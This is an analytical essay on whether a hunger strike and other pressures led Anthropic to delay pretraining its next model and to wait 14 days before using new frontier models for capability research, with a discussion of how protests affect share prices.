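A week into Callender's fast, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

Amodei gave two main reasons for the delay: Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The company had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of both than the company had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had caused the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if it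 had to.

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He called this a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

#### How much it slows things down

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought the group's model slightly underestimated the effect.

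Both can be right, because they measure different things. Six weeks is how much later one training run begins. Meanwhile Anthropic's researchers go on running smaller experiments and improving their methods, and its competitors go on with everything. On Lifland's figures, each day by which dangerous capabilities slip costs Anthropic two to three weeks of waiting:

42 / 3 = 14 days

42 / 2 = 21 days

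The 14-day wait got less attention but might matter more. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic maintained the wait while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The wait delays the use of each new model, so its effect adds up, whereas the delay to pretraining happens once. Lifland welcomed both measures but thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, probably under an agreement with China.

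Some readers wondered whether there had been a real delay. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would surely expose a false claim that prominent. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. They could in principle check whether the delay was real, but nobody has published a confirmation yet.

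#### Whether the hunger strike had anything to do with it

The two-week delay doesn't match any of Callender's eight conditions, and he kept fasting after the announcement. It is closer to the slogan on his sign and to the crowd's demand on the day of the IPO for an end to recursive self-improvement, though it falls far short of a ban.

The timing is also weak evidence. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided "recently", which could mean before Callender arrived on November 23. Amodei's essay is a sequel to one from September and sets out five principles for federal legislation. Planning all of that within a week of seeing Callender's protest would have been fast.

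Coincidences like this were also fairly likely that autumn. Counting the three pauses described above and this one, OpenAI and Anthropic made four such announcements in the 105 days from August 18 to November 30. If they came at random at that rate, a ten-day fast would overlap with 0.38 of them on average, and the chance of overlapping with at least one would be about a third:

4 × 10 / 105 ≈ 0.38

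1 − e^(−0.38) ≈ 0.32

No one at Anthropic has mentioned the fast in connection with the delay.

#### Other causes

Several other groups were pressing Anthropic at the same time, and some of them had asked for something closer to what it did.

Coxon's resignation in early September is one possible reason for Amodei's call for a slower pace, since Amodei's first essay on the subject appeared within days of it. The employees' campaign for pacing is another, since the titles of both his essays build on a phrase that Roon used about the open letter on September 2, before the first essay came out.

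On November 18, the day before the IPO, a statement came out calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had organized the well-known 2023 warning about extinction, gathered the signatures. The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited its decision in February to drop its commitment to pause. Within a week, more than 1,000 people had signed, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster. Twelve days after the statement came out, Amodei announced a delay in training and a limit on using new models to build better ones. Those measures respond to the accusations far more directly than to Callender. But twelve days is very little time to rearrange a major training run, so the statement may have affected how Amodei explained the decision more than the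 decision itself.

Politicians gave Anthropic another reason. Lotz noted that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Most of Amodei's essay is about what a federal law should contain, and a company that already follows part of its own proposal can argue for it more credibly. One of StanislavKrym's commenters noticed that the delay would end around the time the new Congress took office.

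Investors could have pushed for or against the delay. It might let a rival catch up, but shareholders would be even unhappier if someone stole the weights of a model that had been very expensive to train. Anthropic had just raised about $81 billion, so it had enough money to wait.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decisions forced by circumstances in ways that aren't obvious. From outside, the November delay could be either a choice to do the right thing or a forced decision. On the evidence so far, Callender's fast is among the least likely of the proposed causes. The movement as a whole is a somewhat more likely cause, because three years of protest may have made employees more willing to sign letters or resign, but nobody has traced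 that link either.

### What protests do to share prices

If protests cost companies money, the stock market is one place to look for it. Brayden King and Sarah Soule did so in *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), using protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990. They measured each company's "abnormal return", which is the part of a change in its share price that the movement of the wider market doesn't explain:

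abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose a company's shares usually move one and a half times as much as the market. On a day when the market gains 1%, they should rise by 1.5%. If they rise by only 0.9% on the day of a protest, the abnormal return is the difference, −0.6%. One such result proves nothing, but similar results across hundreds of protests would suggest that investors take protests seriously.

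King and Soule found that protests lowered share prices more when they concerned workers or consumers, whom a company can't do without, and when they got more news coverage. The drop was smaller for companies that the press had already covered heavily, probably because investors had plenty of other information.

On that evidence, most AI safety protests should have little effect on investors. They concern the fate of humanity rather than wages or faulty products, and they target some of the most closely watched companies in the world. A boycott like QuitGPT is closer to the kind of protest that worried investors.

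Anthropic's shares rose 17% on November 19, the day people blocked doors at its headquarters and at Nasdaq. King and Soule's method can't show whether investors cared about the blockades, because it requires a record of how a company's shares normally move, and Anthropic's had never traded before. The 17% is the rise from the $83 that Anthropic and its banks had set in advance to the closing price of about $97, so it isn't an ordinary daily return. Banks tend to set that first price low so that the shares will sell, and American IPOs since 1980 have risen by almost a fifth on their first day on average, according to figures kept by the finance professor Jay Ritter.

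The protests' effect on the share price is unknown because nobody can tell how far the shares would have risen without them. If they would have risen 18% instead of 17%, the protests cost the company's owners a percentage point, or more than $17 billion on a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion, but the protests may also have cost them nothing. American markets close at 1 p.m. San Francisco time, so some of the events outside Anthropic's headquarters may have come too late to affect the price at all. The following weeks do not settle the question either. The shares dropped below $83 within a week and stood about 45% above that level by December 4. Callender was outside for much of that time, but his presence cannot plausibly explain both the fall and the rise.

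### What executives say moves them

Amodei has written that AI companies influence one another partly through hiring. Many people who join Anthropic choose it for a particular safety practice, he wrote, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. By his account, once a few of them have done this, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He has seen customers and the media have a similar effect, though less often.

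This is a flattering story for Anthropic to tell, and Mowshowitz pointed out that candidates who want to fit in there have a reason to praise whatever the company is proud of, so other companies may get a false idea of what recruits care about. Still, the story fits King and Soule's finding about workers and Google's withdrawal from Maven.

It also suggests that a protest can be useful even if the chief executive never replies. An engineer with offers from two companies can ask each one why a man is on hunger strike outside, or whether it would join a pause, though no one has yet reported doing so. Recruiters would then have to answer someone the company wants to hire.
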